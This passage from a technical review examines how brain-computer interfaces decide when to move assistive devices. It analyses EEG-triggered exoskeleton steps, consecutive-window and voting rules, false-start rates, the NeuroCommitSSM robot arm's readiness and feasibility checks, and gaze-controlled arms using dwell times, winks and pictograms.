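| Patient and session | Steps started by the decoder | Success rate | Steps started by the experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, first | 21 of 25 | 84% | 0 |
| P1, second | 20 of 36 | 56% | 4 |
| P2, second | 24 of 28 | 86% | 0 |
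| P3, first | 7 of 14 | 50% | 2 |
| P3, second | 2 of 11 | 18% | 14 |
| P4, second | 23 of 27 | 85% | 0 |

López-Larraz and colleagues give the patients' average success rate as 77.6%, but this covers only the four sessions they considered successful and leaves out P3. With P3's two sessions included, the average drops to 63%. Even that overstates the decoder's performance, because it excludes trials in which the experimenter started the step manually after the decoder kept failing.

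The decoder kept running during rest and preparation, when the controller ignored its output. In the patients' successful sessions, it produced at least one trigger in 40% of the three-second preparation periods and 63% of the five-second rest periods. For the healthy men, the figures were 52% (55% in the paper's abstract) and 67%. If the triggers came at random moments, the patients' decoders produced one every five to six seconds on average, even though each trigger needed five agreeing windows. Some triggers during rest may reflect real movement, because patients shifted their position after a step, but during preparation they had been told to relax.

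These false triggers also inflate the success rate. The patients had three seconds to make an attempt, the same length as the preparation period, and a trigger that would have come anyway counted as a success. If 40% of three-second periods contain such a trigger, a decoder that detects about 62% of attempts will appear to detect 77.6%.

So the exoskeleton stayed still mainly because of the timing restriction. That restriction works well in a clinic, where someone can play a tone before each step. But someone who wants to walk across their kitchen would need to start whenever they choose, and the system would then have to rely on the five-window rule.

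The patients felt safe. They gave safety an average of 4.25 out of 5, but only 2.5 for comfort.

### What five in a row should achieve

Suppose a decoder mistakes a resting window for a command with probability *p*, and each error is independent of the one before. A correct window resets the count, so the average wait until *N* errors occur in a row is

mean wait = (p^−N − 1) / (1 − p) windows

A decoder that makes ten decisions a second and is wrong on 5% of resting windows would cause a false start every 2 seconds on average if one window were enough to start the robot. Requiring three windows in a row would raise that average to 14 minutes, and requiring five would raise it to 94 hours. Each extra window multiplies the average time between false starts by about 20, the inverse of the 5% error rate.

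The same formula gives the average time the rule takes to accept a command the user does intend, with *p* now the probability that the decoder recognises the command in a single window. At 90%, five in a row takes 0.7 seconds on average. At 65% it takes 2.2 seconds, because the decoder misses more windows and each miss restarts the count. The rule can therefore exasperate a user with weak brain signals even if it hardly slows down one with clear signals.

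With a 0.7-second wait, the patients in Toledo still had a false start every five or six seconds. The delay would be easy to justify if it reduced false starts from one every two seconds to one every four days.

### Why it achieves much less

The calculation assumes independent errors, but errors from overlapping windows tend to cluster. In the walking exoskeleton, a brief jaw twitch stays in the one-second window for 16 updates. If it is strong enough to cause the same misclassification each time, it produces 16 agreeing readings, more than three times the five required. Other disturbances, such as shifting one's weight to keep balance, last longer.

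If the decoder is still wrong on 5% of resting windows, but an error follows another error with probability 0.8, errors come in runs that average five windows. A new run begins once every 100 windows on average, and the probability that it lasts at least five windows is 0.8⁴, or 41%. A false start then occurs about every 244 windows, which is 24 seconds instead of 94 hours. To reduce false starts to one an hour, the system would need about 28 agreeing windows, or nearly three seconds.

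The results from Toledo are consistent with this. If the errors had been independent, the patients' decoders would have had to misread about 46% of resting windows to produce a trigger every five or six seconds. The decoders may have been that inaccurate, but more likely they made fewer errors, which came in clusters.

Researchers have adopted rules that require several agreeing outputs without testing them much. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* compares four systems that required between two and five. Tests of the system that required four confirmed that the rule made it more accurate but slower. The developers of the two most recent systems, which required two and three, did not test whether the rule helped.

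In *Enhancing Robustness of Asynchronous EEG-Based Movement Prediction using Classifier Ensembles*, Kueper, Kartik and Kirchner (2026) have since directly compared requiring one, two or three positive windows in a row, using recordings of 14 healthy people who reached for a button whenever they liked. The decoders analyzed a one-second window every 50 milliseconds. A detection counted as correct if it came between 0.75 seconds before the movement and 0.15 seconds after it. Two windows generally worked better than one. A third often brought no further gain and made results worse for several decoders, probably because more real movements went undetected within the time limit.

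In the same experiment, accuracy on single windows was a poor guide to accuracy on whole trials. Each decoder used alone had a median accuracy above 84% on single windows, but handled only 35% to 57.5% of whole trials correctly. Each trial included more than three seconds of rest, or about 65 windows, and a false detection in any of them made the whole trial a failure.

### Voting and second opinions

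Majority voting is a more lenient rule. The review *Electromyography-Based Control of Lower Limb Prostheses* describes a common version in which a powered leg changes walking mode only when at least three of the last five windows indicate the same new mode. A single conflicting window doesn't reset the count, so real commands take effect sooner. The table compares the rules for a decoder that makes ten decisions a second and is wrong on 5% of resting windows. The last two columns assume the windows are independent.

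| Rule | False start, independent errors | False start, clustered errors | Wait at 90% detection | Wait at 65% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One window | every 2 s | every 10 s | 0.1 s | 0.2 s |
| Three of the last five | every 2.7 min | every 15 s | 0.3 s | 0.5 s |
| Three in a row | every 14 min | every 15 s | 0.4 s | 0.8 s |
| Five in a row | every 94 h | every 24 s | 0.7 s | 2.2 s |

With independent errors, five in a row is about 2,000 times safer than the majority vote. With clustered errors it isn't even twice as safe, and a user with weak signals waits four times as long. For most EEG systems the vote looks like the better choice. (Some brain-controlled wheelchairs use a third method and accumulate evidence gradually.)

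The two kinds of rule may perform about equally well in practice. *Dual Window Pattern Recognition Classifier for Improved Partial-Hand Prosthesis Control* (Earley, Hargrove and Kuiken, 2016) compared them on nine people with intact hands and two with partial-hand amputations, who used muscle signals to choose grasps for a virtual hand. One rule kept the hand frozen until the decoder had detected a grasp continuously for 125 or 250 milliseconds. The other took a majority vote. Among the nine people with intact hands, the first rule shortened the time to select the right grasp by 0.75 seconds and the second by 0.99, a difference that was not significant. Adding a delay made people faster because correcting a wrong grasp meant opening the hand fully and trying again.

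Users will tolerate only a limited delay. *On the identification of sensory information from mixed nerves* puts the delay a prosthesis user wouldn't notice at roughly 175 to 300 milliseconds, which is enough time for only a few votes.

If a decoder tends to repeat its mistakes in successive windows, it makes sense to check its output against another source. Kueper and colleagues multiplied the probabilities from two different kinds of decoder that analyzed the same window. Combined with the two-window rule, this produced 65% correct trials, compared with 50% for the best single decoder without the rule, and reduced early detections. Both decoders still used the same EEG, so a strong twitch could cause errors in both at once.

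Muscle signals provide more independent evidence. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid EEG–EMG intention decoding for real-time triggering of a lower-limb exoskeleton*, combined EEG with EMG from six muscles in each leg. Seven healthy people walked with the exoskeleton, which was supposed to help each leg as it began to swing. It did so in 95% of 420 swings, with an average delay of 0.28 seconds, and activated falsely 20 times. However, the system accepted triggers only around the point in the stride where a swing was due, much as in Toledo, and the researchers did not test starting or stopping. The method also needs leg muscles that still respond when the person tries to walk.

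### Slow to start, quick to stop

The five-window rule suits starting but not stopping, because the exoskeleton would keep walking during the wait. The wait may also be longer than before a start, since walking disturbs the EEG and the decoder will recognise fewer windows correctly. If the decoder recognised 65% of windows correctly, a stop command would take 2.2 seconds with the five-window rule, compared with less than 0.2 seconds if one window were enough.

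Ferrero, Soriano-Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Brain–machine interface based on deep learning*, had five healthy people use EEG to start and stop a walking exoskeleton at moments of their own choosing. The exoskeleton balances by itself, so a mistake could not easily cause a fall. The decoder classified 64% of EEG windows correctly while people stood and 60% while they walked. Participants failed to start the exoskeleton in only one of 50 trials, but stopping it was much less reliable. The average time to issue a stop command ranged from 5.5 to 31.5 seconds across sessions, although participants may have spent some of that time deliberately walking to the next marked stopping area. The exoskeleton also stopped when nobody wanted it to, and at most about 63% of the stops in any session were successful.

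So acting on the first sign of a stop command isn't enough if the command comes from EEG. In *Brain-machine interface based on transfer-learning for detecting the appearance of obstacles* (2023), Quiles, Ferrero and colleagues tried to detect the wish to stop when a laser line suddenly appeared on the floor. In recordings of people on a treadmill, their first decoder produced 31.8 false stops a minute, or about one every two seconds. They then trained a second decoder on the first one's correct and false detections, which cut the rate to 3.9 a minute. With two patients who had incomplete spinal cord injuries and wore an exoskeleton, the rate was 7.7 a minute, and only 38% of repetitions had a correct stop and no false one.

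These results favour a separate, more reliable stop signal, such as the glance in the previous section or a button for someone who can use their hands. It should take effect at once, without the wait for agreeing readings, but a walking exoskeleton can't freeze with one foot in the air. Ferrero and colleagues' exoskeleton finished the step and brought the legs together.

Designers can also choose a start rule that makes the device stop easily. The review of EEG-controlled devices describes a 2015 robot arm that moved only while the last five outputs agreed, so a single different output stopped it. Later systems kept moving until two or three outputs in a row indicated a change. This makes movement smoother, as does the hysteresis used by the robot arm in the next section, but unwanted movements also last longer.

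### False movements and the brain's learning

In rehabilitation, a false start may do harm even if nobody falls. The patient is supposed to learn by feeling the limb move when they try to move it, so a robot that moves while they are resting rewards rest instead of effort.

*Investigating the cortical effect of false positive feedback on motor learning* (Jeong, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a hand exoskeleton on 12 healthy people and four who had had a stroke. A green light told them when to imagine opening and closing the hand, and they rested in between. In one condition, the exoskeleton moved whenever the decoder detected an imagined movement, including during rest. In the other, it ignored detections during rest, as the walking exoskeleton did. The researchers had removed the part of their decoder that normally suppresses false detections, so that there would be enough to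 study. They used near-infrared light to measure the rise in blood oxygen over the part of the brain that controls the hand, which indicates how active that area is.

In the healthy group, imagining the movement activated this area less when the exoskeleton also made false movements (P = 0.038). Peak activation in attempts straight after a false movement was lower than in the condition without false movements (P = 0.022), while the difference for other attempts was not significant (P = 0.099). But when Jeong and colleagues compared the two kinds of attempt within the same condition, their peaks did not differ significantly (P = 0.116), which weakens the evidence that each false movement disrupts the next attempt. The stroke patients showed a similar tendency, but there were only four of them and the differences in peak activation were not significant.

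Unlike the others, one healthy participant showed stronger activation after false movements, and the researchers excluded this person from the analysis as an outlier. They suggest that the errors may have motivated the participant to try harder.

Jeong and colleagues measured brain activity during a single day of training, so we don't know whether patients would recover less movement. Training can evidently have some effect despite false movements. In *Induction of Neural Plasticity Using a Low-Cost Open Source Brain-Computer Interface*, the brain's connections to the forearm muscles were 67% more excitable half an hour after training with a wrist exoskeleton, even though the system made 1.2 false detections a minute. The study didn't compare this with training free of false movements, which might have worked better.

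A stricter start rule could reduce this harm, but it delays the movement, and López-Larraz and colleagues cite evidence that the brain learns best when movement closely follows intention. Ignoring detections during rest could reduce the harm without delaying a real attempt. Another option is to pause after each movement. In *Associative cued asynchronous BCI induces cortical plasticity in stroke patients*, the system switched itself off for five seconds after every detection, which would keep one long disturbance from triggering several movements in a row.

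## A robot arm that decides separately what the user wants and when to move

The walking exoskeleton in Toledo could only take steps, so its decoder only had to detect when the patient was trying to take one. A robot arm in a kitchen might pour a drink, pick up a spoon or open a drawer, so its software has to estimate which of these the user wants and whether to start now. Someone who glances at a cup while finishing a sentence may well want a drink, but it would be too early for the arm to move.

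NeuroCommitSSM, which Sultan and colleagues described in July 2026, estimates what the user wants separately from when to move. It combines EEG, EMG and eye tracking into a score for how ready the user is to act. The arm starts only if that score stays high for long enough and the robot has checked that it can carry out the movement. On recorded signals, the system rarely triggered while people were resting, but it failed to respond in most trials.

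### Recognising an action and judging the moment

Engineers have long treated detecting whether the user intends any command as a separate problem. Mason and Birch (2000), in *A Brain-Controlled Switch for Asynchronous Control Applications*, tested an EEG switch that only had to distinguish deliberate commands from alert idleness. It detected 38% to 81% of commands, at false positive rates of 0.3% to 11.6%. They used real finger movements in place of imagined ones because a real movement shows exactly when the person meant to act.

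People also seem to make these decisions partly separately. Zapparoli, Seghezzi and Paulesu (2017), in *The What, the When, and the Whether of Intentional Action*, compared 15 brain-imaging studies and found that choosing what to do, when to do it and whether to do it at all involved partly different brain regions. But only five of the studies covered timing, and some of the regions lie deep in the brain, where scalp electrodes pick up little.

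NeuroCommitSSM makes three estimates that roughly match this division: the probability that the user is acting rather than resting, a guess at which of five everyday tasks the user is doing, and a readiness score between 0 and 1. Its neural network learned readiness only from the period around the start of a movement, not from rest, so the score could be high while the user is doing nothing. To prevent this, the software sets the score to zero whenever the probability of action is too low.

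The guess at the task was right 65.7% of the time with all sensors and 35.3% with EEG alone, compared with 20% for random guessing. Sultan and colleagues point out that wrong guesses don't make starting less safe, because the decision to start doesn't depend on the guess. That is true of false activations, but an arm that relied on this guess would often start at the right moment and perform the wrong task.

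### The rule for starting

The software analyzes the latest two seconds of signal and updates the result every 0.25 seconds. The rule has four parts:

score = readiness if p(action) ≥ gate threshold, otherwise 0

switch turns on: score > upper threshold for N windows in a row

switch turns off: score < lower threshold

arm starts: switch is on, and the robot's checks have held for a set time

Sultan and colleagues call turning the switch on a "commit". The two thresholds create hysteresis: turning the switch on takes a higher score than keeping it on. Similarly, a thermostat might start the heating at 19 degrees and stop it at 21, so that the boiler doesn't keep switching on and off around 20.

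The table applies the rule to a short invented series of scores. The upper threshold is 0.7, the lower one is 0.4, and N is three. The robot's checks must hold for two updates in a row.

| Time | Score | Path to the cup | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 s | 0.35 | clear | Switch off |
| 0.25 s | 0.76 | clear | One high score |
| 0.50 s | 0.62 | clear | Count returns to zero |
| 0.75 s | 0.74 | blocked | One high score |
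| 1.00 s | 0.81 | blocked | Two high scores |
| 1.25 s | 0.86 | blocked | Switch turns on, arm waits |
| 1.50 s | 0.66 | clear | Switch stays on, arm waits |
| 1.75 s | 0.58 | clear | Arm starts |
| 2.00 s | 0.36 | clear | Switch turns off |

The peak at 0.25 seconds is too short to trigger anything. The switch turns on at 1.25 seconds, but something, perhaps a carer's hand, is blocking the path, so the arm waits until the path has been clear for two updates. By then the score has dropped to 0.58. With a single threshold of 0.7, the switch would have turned off at 1.50 seconds and the arm would never have started.

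Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle (2026), in *When to Act*, use the same pair of thresholds for a device that steadies people with tremor, and add a short pause after every switch. They prefer missed commands to false ones because a missed command leaves the device passively following the user's movement, while a false one makes it push on the user's body.

As with the walking exoskeleton, requiring several high scores in a row gives limited protection, because a single twitch can affect eight overlapping windows. The robot's own checks are more independent, since a twitch doesn't affect the camera image.

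### Checking that the arm can do it

Before the arm starts, the software checks that the camera can see the target and estimate its distance, that the scene is steady and that no obstacle is too close. It also checks that the arm can reach the target within the limits of its joints and without hitting anything. If the user is ready before the robot is, the system stays in an intermediate "assist" state until the checks pass.

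Bustamante, Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility Checking and Constraint Refinement for Shared Control in Assistive Robotics*, measured how well a robot can predict that a movement will fail. They used EDAN, a wheelchair-mounted arm that people steer with muscle signals or a joystick. When the robot's hand comes near an object it can help with, the software simulates the whole task, such as turning the hand towards a mug, reaching, grasping and lifting. If the software finds no path that avoids obstacles and joint limits, it doesn't switch on its assistance. Without this check, users might steer most of the way to the mug before the arm got stuck at a joint limit they couldn't see.

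The real arm failed to grasp a mug in nine of 20 attempts. The software predicted eight of those failures, but it also predicted failure in three attempts that succeeded. In 447 simulated attempts, it predicted 89% of failures, but the published rates imply that it also rejected nearly half of the attempts that would have worked. An experimenter and an automatic program controlled the arm in these tests, and the researchers deliberately included awkward starting positions, so the share of wrong rejections may be lower in ordinary use.

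When the robot wrongly rejects a command, the user sees a missed command, which is puzzling if nothing visible is in the way. Bustamante and colleagues want the robot to explain its refusals in future.

The software took an average of 0.43 to 0.63 seconds to find that a task was impossible. For possible tasks it took 1.6 to 2.9 seconds, because it also worked out how much freedom to leave the user along the way. It does this before the movement starts, so it can't account for a person or pet that moves into the path later. NeuroCommitSSM repeats its camera checks during the movement and aborts if they fail.

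### False commits per hour

Sultan and colleagues recorded 32 adults aged 18 to 46 doing five everyday tasks. They tested the system on each participant after training it only on data from others. This is a hard test because brain and muscle signals differ greatly between people, and it suggests how the system might work for a new user who hasn't calibrated it.

With all sensors, the system made 0.75 false commits per 1,000 resting windows. At four windows a second, or 14,400 an hour, that is about 11 per hour of rest. The table converts some of the other results the same way. The other three systems are simpler or more standard models, and their output went through the same rule.

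| System | Sensors | False commits per 1,000 resting windows | Per hour of rest | Trials with a commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroCommitSSM | all | 0.75 | 11 | 30% |
| Linear model | all | 2.37 | 34 | 44% |
| Transformer | all | 6.49 | 93 | 85% |
| Convolutional network | all | 8.56 | 123 | 83% |
| NeuroCommitSSM | EEG only | 0.29 | 4 | 18% |
| Convolutional network | EEG only | 99.95 | 1,439 | 85% |
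| NeuroCommitSSM | EMG only | 0.89 | 13 | 23% |
| Convolutional network | EMG only | 0.94 | 14 | 52% |

With EEG alone, the convolutional network would have made a false commit every 2.5 seconds, and NeuroCommitSSM one every 14 minutes. NeuroCommitSSM made fewer false commits with EEG alone than with all its sensors because it committed less often in general. Its estimate of whether the person was acting was worse with EEG alone, wrong in 22% of resting windows compared with 5% with all sensors.

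NeuroCommitSSM's eleven false commits an hour are still a lot for a robot arm. Candrea and colleagues, using electrodes on the brain, got 1.74 false clicks an hour at their strictest setting. The robot's checks would block some of NeuroCommitSSM's false commits, but not when a cup is clearly visible and within reach, as it often is at a table.

The figure also depends heavily on the settings. When one of the three sensors was missing, NeuroCommitSSM averaged about 0.5 false commits per 1,000 resting windows in the main results, but its standard version averaged 7.48 in a separate comparison of design variants. The switch also changed state more than twice as often in that comparison, so it probably used looser thresholds. At 7.48, the system would make 108 false commits an hour, more than the transformer made with all its sensors.

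### Rest outside the laboratory

The resting windows came from laboratory trials, and the switch restarted in each one. The hourly figures apply to home use only if people there produce similar signals, including when they doze or laugh at the television.

*Implanted brain-computer interface functionality during nighttime in late-stage amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* (Leinders, Aarnoutse and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman with ALS who operated a communication device through electrodes on the surface of her brain. She clicked by briefly attempting to tap her fingers, and if she kept trying for more than 7.6 seconds, the system opened a menu for calling a caregiver. This worked very accurately by day. The researchers then ran the same decoders on 86.2 hours of recordings from nights when she was not using the device, so every detection was false. The decoders detected 245 clicks an hour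 and 13 of the long commands.

The long commands are the more worrying result for a rule like NeuroCommitSSM's, because even a requirement of nearly eight seconds did not prevent them. The brain rhythms behind the commands were stronger and more variable at night. Mason and Birch had warned that recognising when to turn a system on is harder than recognising a command from someone who is alert but idle, because turning it on requires telling the command apart from every other brain state.

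Leinders and colleagues solved the problem with a pattern that was unlikely to arise by chance. The woman timed it by her ventilator. She attempted to move her hand during one four-second breath, rested during the next, and repeated this about 11 times, so calling a caregiver took about a minute and a half. False calls occurred on 8% of 337 nights and missed calls on 15%. When the researchers reduced the repetitions from 11 to 10, she had two false calls the following night, and they changed it back. She preferred missed calls to false ones, unlike the men who had asked for a more sensitive click and a more sensitive glove.

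A minute and a half is tolerable for calling someone at night but far too long for each movement of a robot arm. A pattern like this might be more useful for turning the arm back on after the user has switched it off. A quicker rule could then control its movements.

### Missed commands

With all sensors, NeuroCommitSSM committed at least once in only 30% of trials. If each attempt had the same chance, a user would need more than three attempts on average to start the arm. The rate varied greatly between participants, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

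Sultan and colleagues attribute the low rate to the rule, which they made strict so that brief peaks in the score would not start the arm. That can't be the whole explanation, because the transformer and the convolutional network committed in more than 80% of trials under the same rule. NeuroCommitSSM's readiness score probably stays high for a shorter time, since the network learned it from the period around the start of a movement.

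NeuroCommitSSM misses more attempts than the transformer, but a larger share of its commits are genuine. If a user made 20 attempts to start the arm in an otherwise restful hour, NeuroCommitSSM would respond to about six and add 11 false commits, so about one commit in three would be genuine. The transformer would respond to 17 attempts but add 93 false commits, so fewer than one in six would be genuine. With this many errors, neither model seems ready for use in a kitchen.

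NeuroCommitSSM's advantage is clearest without EMG. With EEG alone, for example, it committed in 18% of trials, against 7% for the transformer, and made far fewer false commits. With EMG alone, however, the convolutional network made almost the same number of false commits as NeuroCommitSSM and committed in more than twice as many trials. The other systems might also do as well with stricter thresholds, so the comparison does not show that NeuroCommitSSM is better at telling commands from rest in every condition.

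The system also relied mostly on EMG to detect whether people were acting. Its accuracy, averaged over action and rest, was 95.0% with all sensors and 94.2% with EMG alone. It fell to 85.4% without EMG and 78.5% with EEG alone. This reliance on EMG is a drawback for users with weak muscle signals, and Sultan and colleagues have not yet tested the system on people with motor impairments.

### Replaying the signals to a real arm

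To test the complete system, Sultan and colleagues replayed recorded signals to a Kinova Gen3 robot arm. They ran each of the 42 trials under four rules for starting.

| Rule for starting | False starts | Successes | Reported mean time | Mean time per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness only | 11.9% | 40.5% | 16.8 s | 41.5 s |
| Camera checks only | 100% | 42.9% | 19.4 s | 45.3 s |
| Both, without the assist state | 7.1% | 73.8% | 33.8 s | 45.8 s |
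| Full system | 2.4% | 97.6% | 46.3 s | 47.4 s |

With camera checks alone, the arm started during rest every time, because seeing a cup doesn't reveal whether the user wants it. With readiness alone, every start happened while the camera had no reliable estimate of the target's position. The full system succeeded in 41 of 42 trials, compared with 17 for readiness alone, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The evidence on false starts is weaker. They fell from five to one, too few cases for an exact paired test to give a P value below 0.125.

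Sultan and colleagues counted every failed trial as 0 seconds, so a rule that fails more often gets a shorter average time. By these reported averages, the full system is almost three times slower than readiness alone. The last column divides each average by the rule's success rate, which reduces the difference to about six seconds. This comparison is still rough because the rules succeeded in different trials.

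The success rate is hard to reconcile with the low commit rate. A system that commits in 30% of trials should have started the arm in about 13 of the 42, but it succeeded in 41. The replayed trials may have come from people with unusually clear signals, or the replay may have given the score more time to reach the threshold. Success meant "completing the intended behavior", which could also include staying still when the person was resting. The 97.6% success rate is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often the arm would obey a new user's commands.

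Nobody was reacting to the robot in these tests. A user who sees the arm move may follow it with their eyes, tense up or try to correct it, and each of these reactions changes the signals the system depends on. *Context-informed incremental learning improves both the performance and resilience of myoelectric control* reports that when muscle signals control a device, accuracy on recordings is only weakly related to how well people control the device live, although newer evidence suggests a rough correlation.

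Replay also can't show whether a user could stop the arm. The camera checks can abort a movement when the target disappears, but they can't detect that the user has changed their mind. A falling readiness score would be a poor stop signal. The score may fall just because the movement has begun, and the two-second window would delay the response. The arm would be safer with a separate veto signal, such as a sideways glance.

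## A robot arm controlled by gaze

NeuroCommitSSM combined eye tracking with EEG and EMG. Researchers have also built robot arms that respond to gaze alone, for people who can move little besides their eyes. The user looks at a cup, for example, and the arm fetches it. But people also need their eyes to see, so the system has to distinguish looks meant as commands from other looks.

### Finding the object

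Eye-tracking glasses have small cameras that film the pupils and another camera that faces outward. To calibrate them, the wearer looks at several known points while the software records the position of the pupil (*u*, *v*) for each. It then fits a formula that converts pupil positions into positions in the outward camera's image. A common formula for the horizontal position is

x = a + bu + cv + duv + eu² + fv²

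with a second one of the same form for the vertical position. If the glasses slip, the formula no longer fits and the estimates drift.

Even well-calibrated glasses have a small angular error, which matters more at a distance:

error = distance × tan(angle)

Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms*, used eye-tracking glasses with an error of 0.6 degrees. They calculated that this is 9.3 millimetres at 89 centimetres, the reach of their robot arm. That error hardly matters when the target is a cup, but it is about the width of a fork handle.

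The outward camera turns with the head, so the robot still has to work out where in the room the user is looking. Wang, Kogkas and colleagues (2018), in *Free-View, 3D Gaze-Guided, Assistive Robotic System for Activities of Daily Living*, added a fixed camera that measures depth. Their software finds the same visual details in both cameras' images and uses them to calculate the position and direction of the head. It then extends a line from the glasses along the direction of gaze until it meets a 3D model of the scene. If that point is within a centimetre of a recognised object, the software selects it. The calculation took 0.7 seconds, and its average error was 2.3 centimetres.

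### The Midas touch

The main difficulty with gaze control, which the computer scientist Robert Jacob described in 1990, is that if a computer acts on everything a person looks at, they can't look anywhere without giving a command. He called this the "Midas touch", after the king who turned everything he touched into gold. Someone may look at a cup only to check whether it is empty, or while thinking about something else.

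The usual remedy is a dwell time, which requires the user to keep looking at an object before the robot acts. Wang and colleagues set theirs to two seconds as a safety precaution. In their test, five healthy people aged 21 to 26 looked at five objects in turn, and only looks at the mug or the cereal box were supposed to start a task. The system responded correctly to 74 of 75 looks (98.67%). An instructor told the participants where to look, so the test did not measure how often a casual look would start the arm.

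On average, the arm started moving 9.9 seconds after the user began looking at the target. The dwell was only a small part of that delay, and most of it was the time the software needed to locate the gaze point and plan a path. The arm completed 86.67% of the tasks. The system had no obstacle detection, and the arm sometimes hit other objects on the way.

Requiring a shorter dwell on an object makes selection quicker, but the tracker may miss part of the dwell. Fischer-Janzen and colleagues tested gaze selection in a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden experimenter stands in for the software. Twenty-four people without motor impairments chose objects by looking at them, while the experimenter watched their gaze on a screen and started the arm. In 70% of selections, the tracker recorded at least half a second of gaze on the chosen object during the last second before the arm moved. This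 figure was 92% for the cup but only 38% for a small piece of food close to the participant. People tended to look down at the food without lowering their heads, and the tracker is less accurate towards the edge of its view.

These figures add together separate looks at the object, so a rule requiring an unbroken half-second look would miss more selections. The study did not measure accidental selections, because participants were told to look only at the object they wanted.

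### Choosing a dwell time

An invented example shows how dwell time affects both speed and errors. Suppose a user makes ten deliberate selections during a meal and looks at selectable objects 40 more times without meaning to select them. These casual looks last half a second on average, and the share that outlasts a dwell time of *D* seconds is e^(−2D). Each accidental selection takes 10 seconds to correct.

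A user with a steady gaze needs *D* seconds per selection. If another user's tracked gaze slips off the object every two seconds on average, and each slip restarts the count, that user needs an average of 2 × (e^(D/2) − 1) seconds.

| Dwell time | Accidental selections | Ten selections, steady gaze | With corrections | Ten selections, unsteady gaze | With corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 14.7 | 5 s | 152 s | 6 s | 153 s |
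| 1 s | 5.4 | 10 s | 64 s | 13 s | 67 s |
| 1.5 s | 2.0 | 15 s | 35 s | 22 s | 42 s |
| 2 s | 0.7 | 20 s | 27 s | 34 s | 42 s |
| 3 s | 0.1 | 30 s | 31 s | 70 s | 71 s |

Increasing the dwell from half a second to two seconds adds 15 seconds to the steady user's ten selections but prevents 14 accidental ones. When correction time is included, the best dwell is about 2.2 seconds for the steady user and 1.8 for the unsteady one. If a mistake could spill hot tea, counting it as 10 seconds understates the harm, and a longer dwell makes sense. The example probably underestimates accidents, because people may look for a long time at something interesting, such as a moving robot arm.

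Alternatively, the user can confirm a selection by looking at a button away from the object. The arm stays still until they have looked at both. If a stray look at the button follows one accidental selection in ten, a half-second dwell on each target would leave about 1.5 accidental commands instead of 14.7. But the user has to make a second selection every time.

The dwell time could also adapt to the user. In a doctoral thesis, Azizinezhad (2025) replaced the fixed dwell time with software that judges from changes in the pupil whether the user is still deciding or has focused on a choice.

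### Winks and second signals

In *Wink to grasp*, Noronha, Dziemian and colleagues considered long dwells uncomfortable and used winks to trigger the robot. Their software registers a wink when one eye stays closed for at least 0.4 seconds while the other stays open. This distinguishes a wink from a natural blink, which closes both eyes.

In one test, nine healthy people winked to close or open a robotic glove they were wearing. They also tried a spoken word and a finger gesture detected by EMG on the other arm. In a gaze system, a user could look at an object to select it, then use the word or gesture to start the movement. The table compares the results with those for dwell time. For the glove, the error rate includes both failed and accidental commands.

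| Method | Time the user must hold it | Errors | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell, short | 0.5 s | 30% of intended selections missed | 24 non-disabled |
| Dwell, long | 2 s | 1 wrong response to 75 instructed looks | 5 healthy |
| Wink | 0.4 s | 0.23 per command | 9 healthy |
| Spoken word | Not applicable | 0.35 per command | The same 9 |
| Muscle gesture | Not reported | 0.46 per command | The same 9 |

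The error rates with the glove varied widely between people, so winks may not really be better than the other two signals. Even at 0.23 errors per command, a task of ten commands would involve two or three errors. An accidental wink could make the glove drop whatever it was holding, because the same signal opens and closes the glove.

A second signal works only if the user can produce it reliably. Some people who need gaze control can't speak, and others can't wink. The shared-control system in the first section used an imagined movement as its second signal, which avoids both problems but introduces the delays and errors of EEG.

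### Starting a task with a pictogram

When a user looks at a cup, the robot can't determine from gaze alone whether to fill it or bring it to the user's mouth. *Eye-Tracking-Driven Control in Daily Task Assistance for Assistive Robotic Arms* (Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and Van Laerhoven, January 2026) describes a system that uses small pictograms stuck to objects. A user who wants a drink looks at the "Drink" pictogram on a cup, and the robot is supposed to carry out the task. The pictogram is smaller than the cup, so the user can look at the cup without necessarily selecting it.

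The glasses register a steady look at a pictogram in less than a second. The software then cuts the object out of the glasses' image and searches for matching visual details in the image from the robot's camera, so it doesn't need to calculate the position of the user's head. If it finds a match, it sends the robot a message with the task and the object, on average 260 milliseconds after the selection.

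The test had one participant, a member of the research team, and no robot moved. The participant looked at pictograms on a cup, a fork and a bottle in four situations.

| What the robot's camera saw | Looks | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| The same objects, correctly recognised | 74 | 34 (46%) |
| The same objects, deliberately mislabelled | 102 | 59 (58%) |
| Different objects with pictograms | 95 | 45 (47%) |
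| Different objects without pictograms | 98 | 61 (62%) |

(The percentages are calculated from the counts and differ slightly from some in the paper.)

The abstract reports that the system interpreted selections correctly in "up to 97.9% of measurements". That figure comes from the third situation, in which the participant faced away from the robot's objects. Every message there was an error, because it would have sent the arm to an object the user wasn't looking at. The 97.9% seems to count only whether the message named the right type of object, such as a fork. When the robot saw the right objects, 97.1% of messages were correct, but the system sent one for fewer than half of the looks, so a user would need more than two attempts on average.

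The system was about as likely to send a message when the wrong cup, fork and bottle were in the robot's view as when the right ones were. At home, this could happen if the user looked at a pictogram on another table. Fischer-Janzen and colleagues attribute these errors to a threshold that required too few matching details. They later made the threshold stricter but report no new test.

They also found several reasons for missed and mistaken matches. The bottle filled more of the image, which gave the software more details to match, while the white cup was hard to distinguish on a white table. Identical pictograms made different objects look more alike, and daylight from a window changed the images. A single look often triggered the software more than once, so the researchers recorded 156 selections in the first situation, which fell to 74 after they removed duplicates. A real arm would have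 to ignore these repeats.

### What users want from the arm

The Wizard of Oz project included an online survey with a video of the arm. The 34 respondents were 14 people with severe motor disabilities, nine relatives or friends and 11 medical professionals. Seventeen thought that they or the person they cared for could use the system, three did not, and 14 gave no answer. Respondents most often wanted help with eating and drinking, followed by tasks such as switching on lights, opening doors and moving objects.

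Only one respondent had used a robot arm before, and the survey had no question about whether people would feel safe. The 24 non-disabled people who sat in front of the real arm talked about safety more. Several were reassured to learn that the arm would not move past the edge of the table. Opinions on its speed differed, so Fischer-Janzen and colleagues plan to let users adjust the speed.

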